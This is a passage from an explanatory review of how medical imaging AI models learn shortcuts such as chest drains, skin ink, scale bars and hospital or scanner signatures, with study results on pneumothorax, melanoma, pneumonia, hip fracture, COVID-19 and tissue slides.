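| SHOX deficiency (a genetic cause of short stature) | 292 | 5.44 months | 92.5% |
| Silver–Russell syndrome (poor growth from before birth) | 69 | 5.76 months | 91.3% |
| Ullrich–Turner syndrome (a missing or altered X chromosome) | 241 | 6.50 months | 88.0% |
| Pseudohypoparathyroidism (resistance to parathyroid hormone) | 30 | 9.10 months | 70.0% |
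| Mucopolysaccharidosis type III (a storage disorder) | 24 | 3.87 months | 100% |
| Mucopolysaccharidosis type II (a storage disorder) | 19 | 9.53 months | 63.0% |

Most of these errors are larger than Deeplasia's 3.87 months on the competition's test images, but part of the gap comes from having fewer human readings to compare against. The competition used six readings per test image, while Skaf and colleagues had two or three in the first group and five in the second. Readers of the competition's test images differed by a standard deviation of 0.68 years, or 8.2 months. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, even a model that always gave the true bone age would have a mean absolute error of about 6.5 months against one reader, 3.8 against the average of three and 2.7 against the average of six.

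In *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues (2023) tested the competition's third-placed model on patients in São Paulo and found an error of 7.68 months, compared with 4.38 in the competition. The same caution applies here, because a single radiologist supplied the comparison readings. The higher error is therefore not clear evidence that the model did worse in São Paulo.

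Skaf and colleagues compared Deeplasia with human readers by leaving out one reader at a time and measuring both that reader and the model against the average of the others. Deeplasia had the smaller error every time. In the first group, its error was 6.3 to 7.1 months and the readers' was 8.4 to 9.7 months. But the readers ranged from medical students to senior specialists, so this doesn't show that the model is better than a specialist.

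Deeplasia's estimate differed from the readers' average by more than 30 months in six cases, and not all of these were the model's mistakes. For one child with early puberty, one reader gave 156 months and another gave 39, while Deeplasia gave 155.1. The two cases involving storage disorders are more worrying, because five people had read each image and the model's estimate was lower than all five of theirs. For a patient with mucopolysaccharidosis type I, the readers gave between 66 and 96 months and the model gave 45.5.

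Failures like these can't appear in a study that leaves such patients out. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Effectiveness…*, tested their Tanner-Whitehouse model on 560 Korean children after excluding images with bone destruction or congenital anomalies. A good average can also hide failures on unusual patients. Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, found that the 2017 winner did well on external images overall but had clinically significant biases related to sex, age and sexual maturity.

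## What happens when traces of treatment or suspicion are in the image?

Chest drains and ink marks appear in an image because a doctor has treated or suspected a disease, whereas the lead letter beside a child's hand appears whatever the state of the bones. Later images of the patient show the drain or ink as well as the disease. The hospital files these images under the diagnosis, so developers who collect images by diagnosis collect the traces too.

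Taking labels from written reports strengthens the link between signs of treatment and disease labels. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions that software extracted from radiologists' reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some of these images show patients after treatment but still carry a positive label. A report on a patient with a drain will usually name the disease the drain is treating, even if little of the disease is still visible on the X-ray.

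### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on an X-ray as a pale line. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so a model that finds only treated cases misses the patients who most need a diagnosis.

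The best-known evidence of this comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). "Hidden stratification" is their term for a label that covers several distinct kinds of case, so that a good average can conceal poor results on one of them. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a network that another researcher had trained on the NIH images, and many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

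Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall figure mainly described treated patients. That percentage is uncertain, however. If both subgroups were compared with the same images of people without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be the average of the two subgroup values, weighted by their shares of the cases:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91.

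The reported 0.87 would be consistent with drains being present in about 59% of the pneumothorax images. Non-experts later identified drains in 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the official NIH test set, but the 0.87 may come from a different set of images. The gap of 0.17 between the subgroups with and without drains does not depend on the exact share.

A trace of treatment is not always a shortcut. In the same study, a network that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.91 on abnormal images overall. The label "abnormal" included hardware, so recognising the metal was a correct way to assign it. The label "pneumothorax" instead means that there is air around the lung, which the presence of a tube does not establish.

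### Is the drain the cause of the gap?

A lower score on patients without drains does not prove that a model uses drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, and small ones are harder to see, so a model that ignored drains might still do worse on these patients. But a drain that has worked leaves less air to see, which should make the treated cases harder. Subgroup scores alone cannot separate these effects from the shortcut.

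Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with different training data. They trained networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on CheXpert and NIH images. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled the drains in CheXpert. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain, and only the share of pneumothorax cases with drains varied. The table gives the AUROC for the smallest and largest training sets.

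| Pneumothorax cases in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 | NIH, 4,000 | NIH, 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Six times as much data improved every score but narrowed the gap only a little, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH images. The gap was wider on the NIH images, which served as external validation. An ordinary external test on a mixture of cases would have shown the score falling from 0.810 to 0.744, but not that the model did much worse than that on untreated patients. Chest drains are associated with collapsed lungs in both collections, so testing on images from a different hospital does not remove the association.

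Stronger evidence comes from testing a network on images where the usual link between drains and pneumothorax is reversed. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) selected CheXpert training images so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 25% of the other images did. They then tested the network on two balanced sets. In the first, every pneumothorax case had a drain and no other image did, and the AUROC was 0.995. In the second, the pattern was reversed, and the AUROC was 0.226. This means that the network scored a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain above a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax in only about 23% of pairs. Small, faint pneumothoraces could lower the AUROC towards 0.5, but they could hardly lower it to 0.226.

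This is a worst case, like the reversed set of skin images that Pavlak and colleagues used. Kina and Petersen built the imbalance into the training data, and their test sets came from only 100 images. Most of their drain labels came from another network, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a small check, although they kept only its most confident predictions. The experiment shows that a network can learn to rely almost entirely on drains even when the imbalance is not extreme, but it doesn't measure how much a network trained on an ordinary mixture of images relies on them.

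A model's reliance on drains can also look like a difference between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined collections in which the share of patients with drains differed by sex. A network trained and tested on the natural mixture of CheXpert images performed significantly differently for men and women. When the researchers balanced the drains, the difference was no longer significant, and they attributed much of the gap in earlier studies to drains. A developer who responded to such a gap only by adding images of the sex with the lower scores might leave its cause in place. The direction of the gap also varies between studies. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found higher scores for women, while two earlier studies they cite found lower ones.

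### Models trained on images and text

Many newer models learn from X-rays together with their written reports. They learn to represent an image and a matching description by similar lists of numbers. A user can then check an image for a disease without training a new classifier, by comparing the image's numbers with those for a phrase naming the disease and those for a phrase meaning "no findings", and seeing which are closer.

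Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models on the NIH images. Five of them detected pneumothorax better in images with drains, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a measure for rare diseases that adjusts for how common the disease is in the test set. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had little ability to detect pneumothorax in the first place. Its AUROC on another collection was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

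Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the five, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze the part of the model that processes images and attached 17 probes, simple classifiers that predict the diagnosis from the numbers inside the network. Sixteen probes read successive stages of the processing and one read the final output. The researchers trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images, and pneumothorax and an enlarged heart in PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. MedCLIP had not been trained on either collection. The results therefore concern what a classifier can do with MedCLIP's features, not what the unmodified model does.

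On the NIH images, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 reported by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, but the two figures probably measure different things. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, so each subgroup score seems to compare patients who all have drains or all lack them. Within such a group, drains cannot help a model distinguish patients with pneumothorax from those without it. A model that only detected drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap.

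Their main evidence for a drain shortcut comes from the probes at different stages of the network. They defined confidence as the distance of a predicted probability from 0.5, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. In earlier experiments with planted cues, described in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, small objects affected confidence in a network's late stages, while noise across the whole image affected it earlier. A drain is a small object, so a drain shortcut would be expected to affect the late stages. In MedCLIP, confidence stayed low through the first 13 stages and then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for pneumothorax cases. It stayed below 0.25 for images without pneumothorax, but among these it was higher when the image was labelled as showing a drain.

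That pattern is consistent with a drain shortcut but does not prove there is one. Confidence also rose late for pneumothorax cases without drains, as it would if the network recognised the disease itself only in its later stages. The measure also doesn't show which answer the network is confident in, so higher confidence for a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax could mean the network was more certain of either the wrong answer or the right one.

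The PadChest images came from two makes of X-ray machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. The AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.905 overall, 0.893 on Philips images and 0.917 on Imaging Dynamics images, and Pedersen and colleagues saw no shortcut in the confidence curves. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped at the third stage, which would fit a cue spread across the image, such as scanner noise. But the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" in the corner, and the test included only four pneumothorax cases from those machines. The researchers therefore did not settle on a cause for the jump.

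The AUROC for pneumothorax in PadChest was higher overall (0.875) than on images from either Philips (0.801) or Imaging Dynamics (0.852) machines alone. This is another possible sign of shortcut learning. It can happen when a model gives one machine's images higher scores, and Philips machines had supplied 219 of the 248 pneumothorax cases in training. It can also happen if one machine is used for sicker patients, whose images are harder to tell apart.

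Pedersen and colleagues then examined five images. Three, from NIH, were labelled "no drain" but contained a small drain near the top corner. The fourth was plain grey, and the fifth, from PadChest, was a skull X-ray with labels for lung diseases. They also found impossible ages, duplicate images and patients with conflicting records of their sex. The five images were picked out as odd, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but the three mislabelled ones point to a weakness in the drain labels. People labelled drains only in pneumothorax cases. A network labelled the rest and marked a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 test images, or 46%. That seems high, although doctors also use drains to remove fluid. Random errors of this kind would mix the two subgroups and tend to make a real difference look smaller.

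All of these were research models. Finding out whether a commercial product makes the same mistake requires testing it on patients with and without drains.

### Ink and rulers on the skin

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. They often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole so that they or a surgeon can find it again. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues measured how this ink affected a commercial network already approved as a medical device in Europe.

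The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network flagged. Specificity is the share of benign moles that it did not flag, and the remaining benign moles are false alarms.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUROC |
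|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Each mole appeared both with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms. The comparison between patients with and without drains is weaker because those patients may also differ in the size of their pneumothorax. Results were better on the cropped photographs than even on the ones without ink, so cropping must have helped in another way too, perhaps by removing other distractions or enlarging the mole.

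It is less clear why the ink raised the scores. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the network's training images, which numbered over 120,000, but they report no count. Such a shortcut would explain the consistent shift towards melanoma. Alternatively, ink might raise the score because a dark, irregular patch of colour resembles part of a melanoma, in which case the failure would be fragility and not a shortcut. Determining which explanation is right would require examining the training images.

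Scale bars can have an even larger effect. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network from FotoFinder. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a scale bar, the network's specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the network called every benign mole a melanoma.

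Only two of the scale bars significantly reduced the AUROC, although four reduced the specificity. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a scale bar raises every mole's score by a similar amount, the melanomas still score highest, but many benign moles now exceed the fixed threshold for raising an alarm. A clinic that put the same bar in every photograph could therefore get many false alarms from a network with an excellent AUROC. If only some photographs had the bar, the order would get worse too.

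These experiments added rulers to one set of photographs and do not show how rulers affect models trained on the ISIC skin images. Researchers auditing skin image data have flagged rulers only as a possible cue.

Later work also suggests a limit to the ink finding. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network trained to separate melanomas that had grown into deeper skin from those that had not. The study kept photographs with surgical markings. Its reasoning was that every mole in the data needed removal and none was benign, so ink was probably less of a problem, since a marking found on all the cases cannot help a network tell them apart. The paper notes that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often, which would make the ink informative again, but it did not test for this.

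### Plasters in the ISIC collection

Coloured plasters, by contrast, are associated with benign moles. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that about half of the non-cancerous images in the version of ISIC it uses contain a colourful patch. Standard networks learn to treat the patch as a sign that a mole is harmless, and they become less accurate on harmless moles without one. Many of the benign photographs may have come from a clinic or project that used plasters routinely, which is a more plausible explanation for the association than suspicion.

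The patch may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. The same paper notes that the images with patches show the moles at a consistently smaller scale and may be easier to classify even without the patches. As with the drains, a subgroup result reflects both the effect of the cue and the difficulty of the cases.

Researchers usually divide these images into three groups: harmless moles with a plaster, harmless moles without one, and cancers. There is no group for cancers with a plaster, even though such a network would be most likely to miss a melanoma beside one. To measure that risk, researchers would have to add plasters to photographs of melanomas.

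### Which patients does each cue put at risk?

Doctors usually insert a chest drain after they have recognised the pneumothorax. A model that relies on the drain will tend to miss patients who haven't been treated yet, and raise false alarms about patients who have a drain for another reason or whose lung has recovered. The missed cases matter more, since staff are already watching anyone with a drain. In an emergency department where few patients have drains yet, the model would lose its most helpful cue when a quick diagnosis is most useful. Its alarm threshold might also be too high there if developers chose it using a mixture of treated and untreated patients. In a balanced test by Kina and Petersen, a classifier built on Microsoft's MedImageInsight gave probabilities that were too low for patients without drains and too high for those with them.

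Doctors mark suspicious moles with ink before they have a diagnosis, and many marked moles turn out to be benign. The main danger is therefore that a model will mistake a harmless marked mole for melanoma, which could lead to an unnecessary operation. A model that relied on ink might also miss a melanoma that no doctor had noticed or marked. The ink experiment gives little sign of this, since the network flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink, but 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

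Ink can also make software repeat a doctor's opinion while seeming to confirm it. A dermatologist who circles a worrying mole, photographs it and receives a high score may take this as a second opinion, although the circle may have raised the score. Clinics can avoid the problem by photographing the mole before marking the skin and by leaving out the scale bar. Both Winkler studies recommend keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for a network. Doctors can't remove a drain just to get a cleaner X-ray, so developers have to measure performance on untreated patients separately.

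## Can a model tell which hospital or machine made the image?

Networks can often identify almost perfectly which hospital or scanner produced an image. The traces they use can be invisible to people, unlike a chest drain or an ink mark. This does no harm on its own, but it makes a shortcut possible when some hospitals or machines supply a larger share of the diseased images than others.

### How a signature forms and why it predicts disease

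Some of the traces on an X-ray come from how staff take it. Each department has its own lead markers and habits of placing them. Staff also choose the projection, which is the direction the X-rays pass through the body. In a chest X-ray, the beam usually enters from the back if the patient can stand. When the patient is in bed, staff bring a portable machine and the beam usually enters from the front, which changes how large the heart looks and where the shoulders appear.

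The equipment leaves other traces, such as detector noise and the effects of the manufacturer's image processing. The colours of a stained tissue slide depend on the dye recipe and how long the tissue stayed in the dyes.

Disease rates often differ between the places that produce these signatures because hospitals treat different patients and the people or software assigning the labels follow different rules. A network can read a signature without using it to make a diagnosis. To show that the diagnosis relies on the signature, researchers have to change the link between hospital and disease, or the signature itself, and see whether the diagnoses change.

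### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks could tell which hospital an X-ray came from and whether their diagnoses relied on that information. They used chest X-rays from the NIH collection, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (42,396 images) and a network of hospitals in Indiana (3,807 images). Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines on the wards. The software that labelled these images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than in the other two collections.

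A network trained to identify an image's hospital system was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The lead markers in the corners helped, but the network could identify the hospital system without them. When researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

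The researchers then trained pneumonia-detection networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the AUROC on held-out images from these two sources and on the Indiana images, which served as external validation.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
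| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the combined test, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained on that hospital alone. Most of the increase came from comparing patients across hospitals. Suppose we pair a random image with pneumonia from the combined test with a random one without it. At the rates above, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in about 73% of such pairs, and both come from the same hospital in about 25%. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image orders the 73% correctly and has an even chance on the 25%, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

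The 0.931 was therefore misleading, because a hospital might have taken it as a measure of how well the network would sort its own patients. The fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that combining the data damaged the network. Its score there was the highest of the three, although the estimate is imprecise because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Real differences between patients could explain some of that number. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also scored higher on the combined test than on images from either hospital alone, even though it could not have learned that NIH images rarely showed pneumonia. To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only the share of cases that came from each hospital.

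| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, combined held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as in its own held-out test. Any imbalance raised the held-out score but not the Indiana score. Moving the cases to NIH (the last two rows) also raised the held-out score above the balanced result. It should have lowered the score if Mount Sinai patients simply looked sicker, so the networks must have learned whichever link between hospital and pneumonia their training images contained. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, but with so few cases their confidence intervals overlap, so it is less certain that the shortcut made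 the networks worse at a new hospital.

Training on a single hospital's images would not necessarily remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned only afterward, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

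### Scanners and hip fractures

Hospital records contain many other details that might be detectable in an image. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai with 19 such details. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the case, including the scanner, department, technician, urgency of the order and time until a radiologist read the image.

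Models could predict all 19 variables from the X-ray better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for distinguishing the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For fracture, it was 0.78. A model given only the details of the hospital's work predicted fracture better, with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

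The researchers tested whether the image model was detecting the fractures themselves by using test sets with about equal numbers of images with and without a fracture. Every set had the same 207 fracture images, but the researchers varied how they chose the others. For the matched sets, they paired each fracture image with the image without a fracture whose recorded details were most similar.

| How the researchers chose the images without a fracture | AUROC |
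|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched for all five patient details | 0.67 |
| Matched for patient details and hospital details | 0.52 |

In the last test, the model could no longer distinguish broken hips from unbroken ones. The fractures were still there, so a model that had been detecting them should still have found them. Matching for age and sex alone, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

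The results don't show how much of the signal came from the scanner. Patients who had fallen tended to be X-rayed on different machines from other patients, so matching for symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners. The image model was also weak. The researchers passed shrunken images through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per image and fitted a simple classifier to those. They had only 572 fracture images for training. Ten numbers that mainly describe the large differences between scanners may contain very little information about a thin crack in a bone.

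Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a stronger hip fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both the random and the matched images. Gale's group had about twice as many training images as Badgeley's, with fractures in 12% of them rather than 3%, and had checked some of the labels by hand. Their software also cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and kept it at a much higher resolution. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and the Adelaide records contained fewer details to match. Still, the test shows that a network can detect hip fractures without depending on the recorded details of the patient or the hospital.

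Reliance on such details could also mislead a doctor who combines a model's score with other information. If the doctor knows that a patient has fallen, and the score is high partly because the image came from a scanner used for patients who have fallen, the doctor counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient details as if the two were independent, an assumption a doctor would have no reason to question. The AUROC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 of a model that learned from the image and the details together.

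The perfect score of 1.00 was for predicting the scanner from the image, not for predicting fractures. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, incorrectly describes the study as one in which the scanner's identity predicted fracture labels with perfect accuracy. The evidence that the diagnosis depended on details such as the scanner is the fall from 0.77 to 0.52.

### COVID-19 images from different sources

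The hip X-rays with and without fractures all came from the same hospital system. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. A model could identify every infected patient in these datasets by telling the two sources apart.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined what networks learn from such data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built one dataset the way the developers of several published models had. Its 408 positive images came from an online repository that collected them from journal figures and websites, and its negative images came from NIH. A second dataset looked safer because both parts came from the Valencia region of Spain and were released by the same research team, but its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while its 96,270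 negative images came from a single hospital and a different period.

Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own held-out images but poorly on the first dataset, so using sources from one region did not prevent the problem.

The researchers checked other explanations for the loss. Simpler models, which might have had less capacity to learn irrelevant details, generalised no better. Differences in labelling did not explain the loss either. Many positive images in the first dataset came from publications and probably showed obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only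 if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, because the markers differed in style between the two sources. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so damage from the pasting itself is an unlikely explanation. The lead-letter experiment on hand X-rays lacked this control. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because the sources positioned their patients differently.

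In another experiment, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The generators changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease would, but they also added or removed side markers and written annotations and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. Because the lungs and markers changed together, this experiment cannot separate their effects.

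The half of the performance that survived external testing may not have come entirely from the lungs. The differences in patient positioning existed in both datasets, so a network could use them in both. The researchers reasonably inferred that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, but they did not measure the share.

### Beans, beer and knee X-rays

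In all these cases the image could contain real evidence of the disease, so it is hard to tell how much of a good score comes from the shortcut. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in late 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling avoided this problem by training networks to predict two things that a knee X-ray should contain no evidence of: whether a person avoided refried beans, and whether they avoided beer.

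The researchers used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks predicted both beer drinking and bean eating better than chance. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, calls the accuracy surprising. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later commentary, calls the result for beans moderate. Even moderate accuracy needs an explanation, since no one expects eating beans to change how a knee looks on an X-ray.

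The explanation probably involves differences between the clinical centres. For *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), most of the same team trained a standard image network on X-rays from the same initiative, and it identified the centre with over 95% accuracy. The centres also differed significantly in their patients' characteristics and outcomes. If eating habits differed too, a network could predict them by recognising the centre.

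Suppose, for example, that two centres supply equal numbers of X-rays, and that 60% of the people at the first centre and 40% at the second avoid beans. A network could recognise the centre and predict that everyone at the first avoids beans and everyone at the second eats them. It would be right 60% of the time and have an AUROC of 0.60, although it had learned nothing about any individual's diet. Differences in machines and dates could raise these scores further.

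An absurd target, such as whether a patient eats beans, is a better control here than random labels. Random labels have no link to the hospital, so no network can predict them on held-out images, however obvious the hospital's signature is. Eating beans can vary with region, age and background, much as a medical outcome can, so a network could predict it through shortcuts even though it has no plausible sign in the bone. If a network does predict it, the same network's success at predicting, say, future knee pain is weak evidence that it has found a sign of that pain.

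Beer drinking may differ between men and women, and a network might recognise a patient's sex from the knee, so part of the control's result could come from the patient's body rather than the clinic. The score for beans also can't serve as a fixed threshold for other targets, because each target has its own links with the clinic, the machine and the patient. A fair comparison would need an irrelevant target whose links are about as strong as those of the medical one.

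According to Dartmouth Health, the cues the networks used included differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. The researchers tried to remove such cues, with only marginal success. Hill said that when they prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year a clinic took the X-ray.

Several cues in an image can carry overlapping information. If a clinic changed its machine halfway through a study, for example, image noise would give some information about the year, and therefore about who was taking part at the time. A network trained with the clinic's marker covered could then use the noise to reach similar predictions. A small drop in performance after removing one cue therefore does not show that the cue was unimportant to the original network, since the new network may have learned to use another.

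### Stained tissue

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tumour stained with two dyes, one blue-purple and one pink. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with over 20,000 digital images of such slides, has supplied the training data for networks that predict things such as gene mutations and survival. Many hospitals contributed tissue to it. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that these hospitals froze the tissue or preserved it in formalin, stained it in their own way and may have used differently calibrated scanners.

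Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital had contributed a slide, for six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that used only clinical details such as age and tumour stage averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients could not easily account for the result. Software that standardises slide colours made the hospitals somewhat harder to identify, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.850 with every method.

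An artificial version of the problem gave similar numbers. The researchers added the same staining fault to 23 slides chosen at random from a group of 69 breast cancer slides from one hospital. A network separated the 23 from the rest perfectly. The most effective correction, converting the slides to standardised shades of grey, lowered the AUROC only to 0.934, so color correction evidently left other traces of the fault.

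*Biased data, biased AI* found the hospital's signature in networks that weren't trained to detect it. It used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions and two networks of the same design. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network trained to classify cancers in slides from the same atlas did so with more than 86%. Training on cancers had not removed the signature, but these results don't show that the second network used it to classify cancers.

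Howard and colleagues looked for evidence that their networks used information about the hospital by changing how they split patients between training and testing. In the usual procedure, they divided the patients into three groups, trained on two, tested on the third and repeated this until each group had served as the test set. Patients from the same hospital could appear in all three groups. In the alternative, they kept all of a hospital's patients in one group, so that no network was tested on a hospital it had been trained on. An optimisation method chose the groups so that the feature of interest, such as a mutation, was about equally common in each.

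Across 58 clinical and genetic features, keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. Networks could predict 56 of the features under the usual procedure. When the hospitals were kept apart, 51 of those 56 had a lower AUROC, and 20 could no longer be predicted.

These 20 results are a serious reason to doubt published claims that a slide reveals a mutation or a patient's prognosis. They are weaker evidence about why the networks fail. A network that had learned to associate a hospital's colours with a mutation would fail at a new hospital, but so would a fragile network that had learned a real sign of the mutation and could not recognise it in unfamiliar colours. Training on slides in which the mutation is equally common at every hospital, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

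### Four copies of the same machine

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals that pool their data could avoid these problems by buying the same model of scanner. They studied a new kind of imaging, called photoacoustic imaging. The machine sends laser pulses into the body, where tissue absorbs the light and gives off sound. Detectors record the sound, and software turns it into an image that can show, for example, how much oxygen the blood carries.

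The researchers examined four machines of one model, the MSOT Acuity Echo. They found differences in laser energy, sensor noise and the membrane at the tip of the probe. One machine had broken sensors, which left streaks, and electrical noise, which produced rings. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

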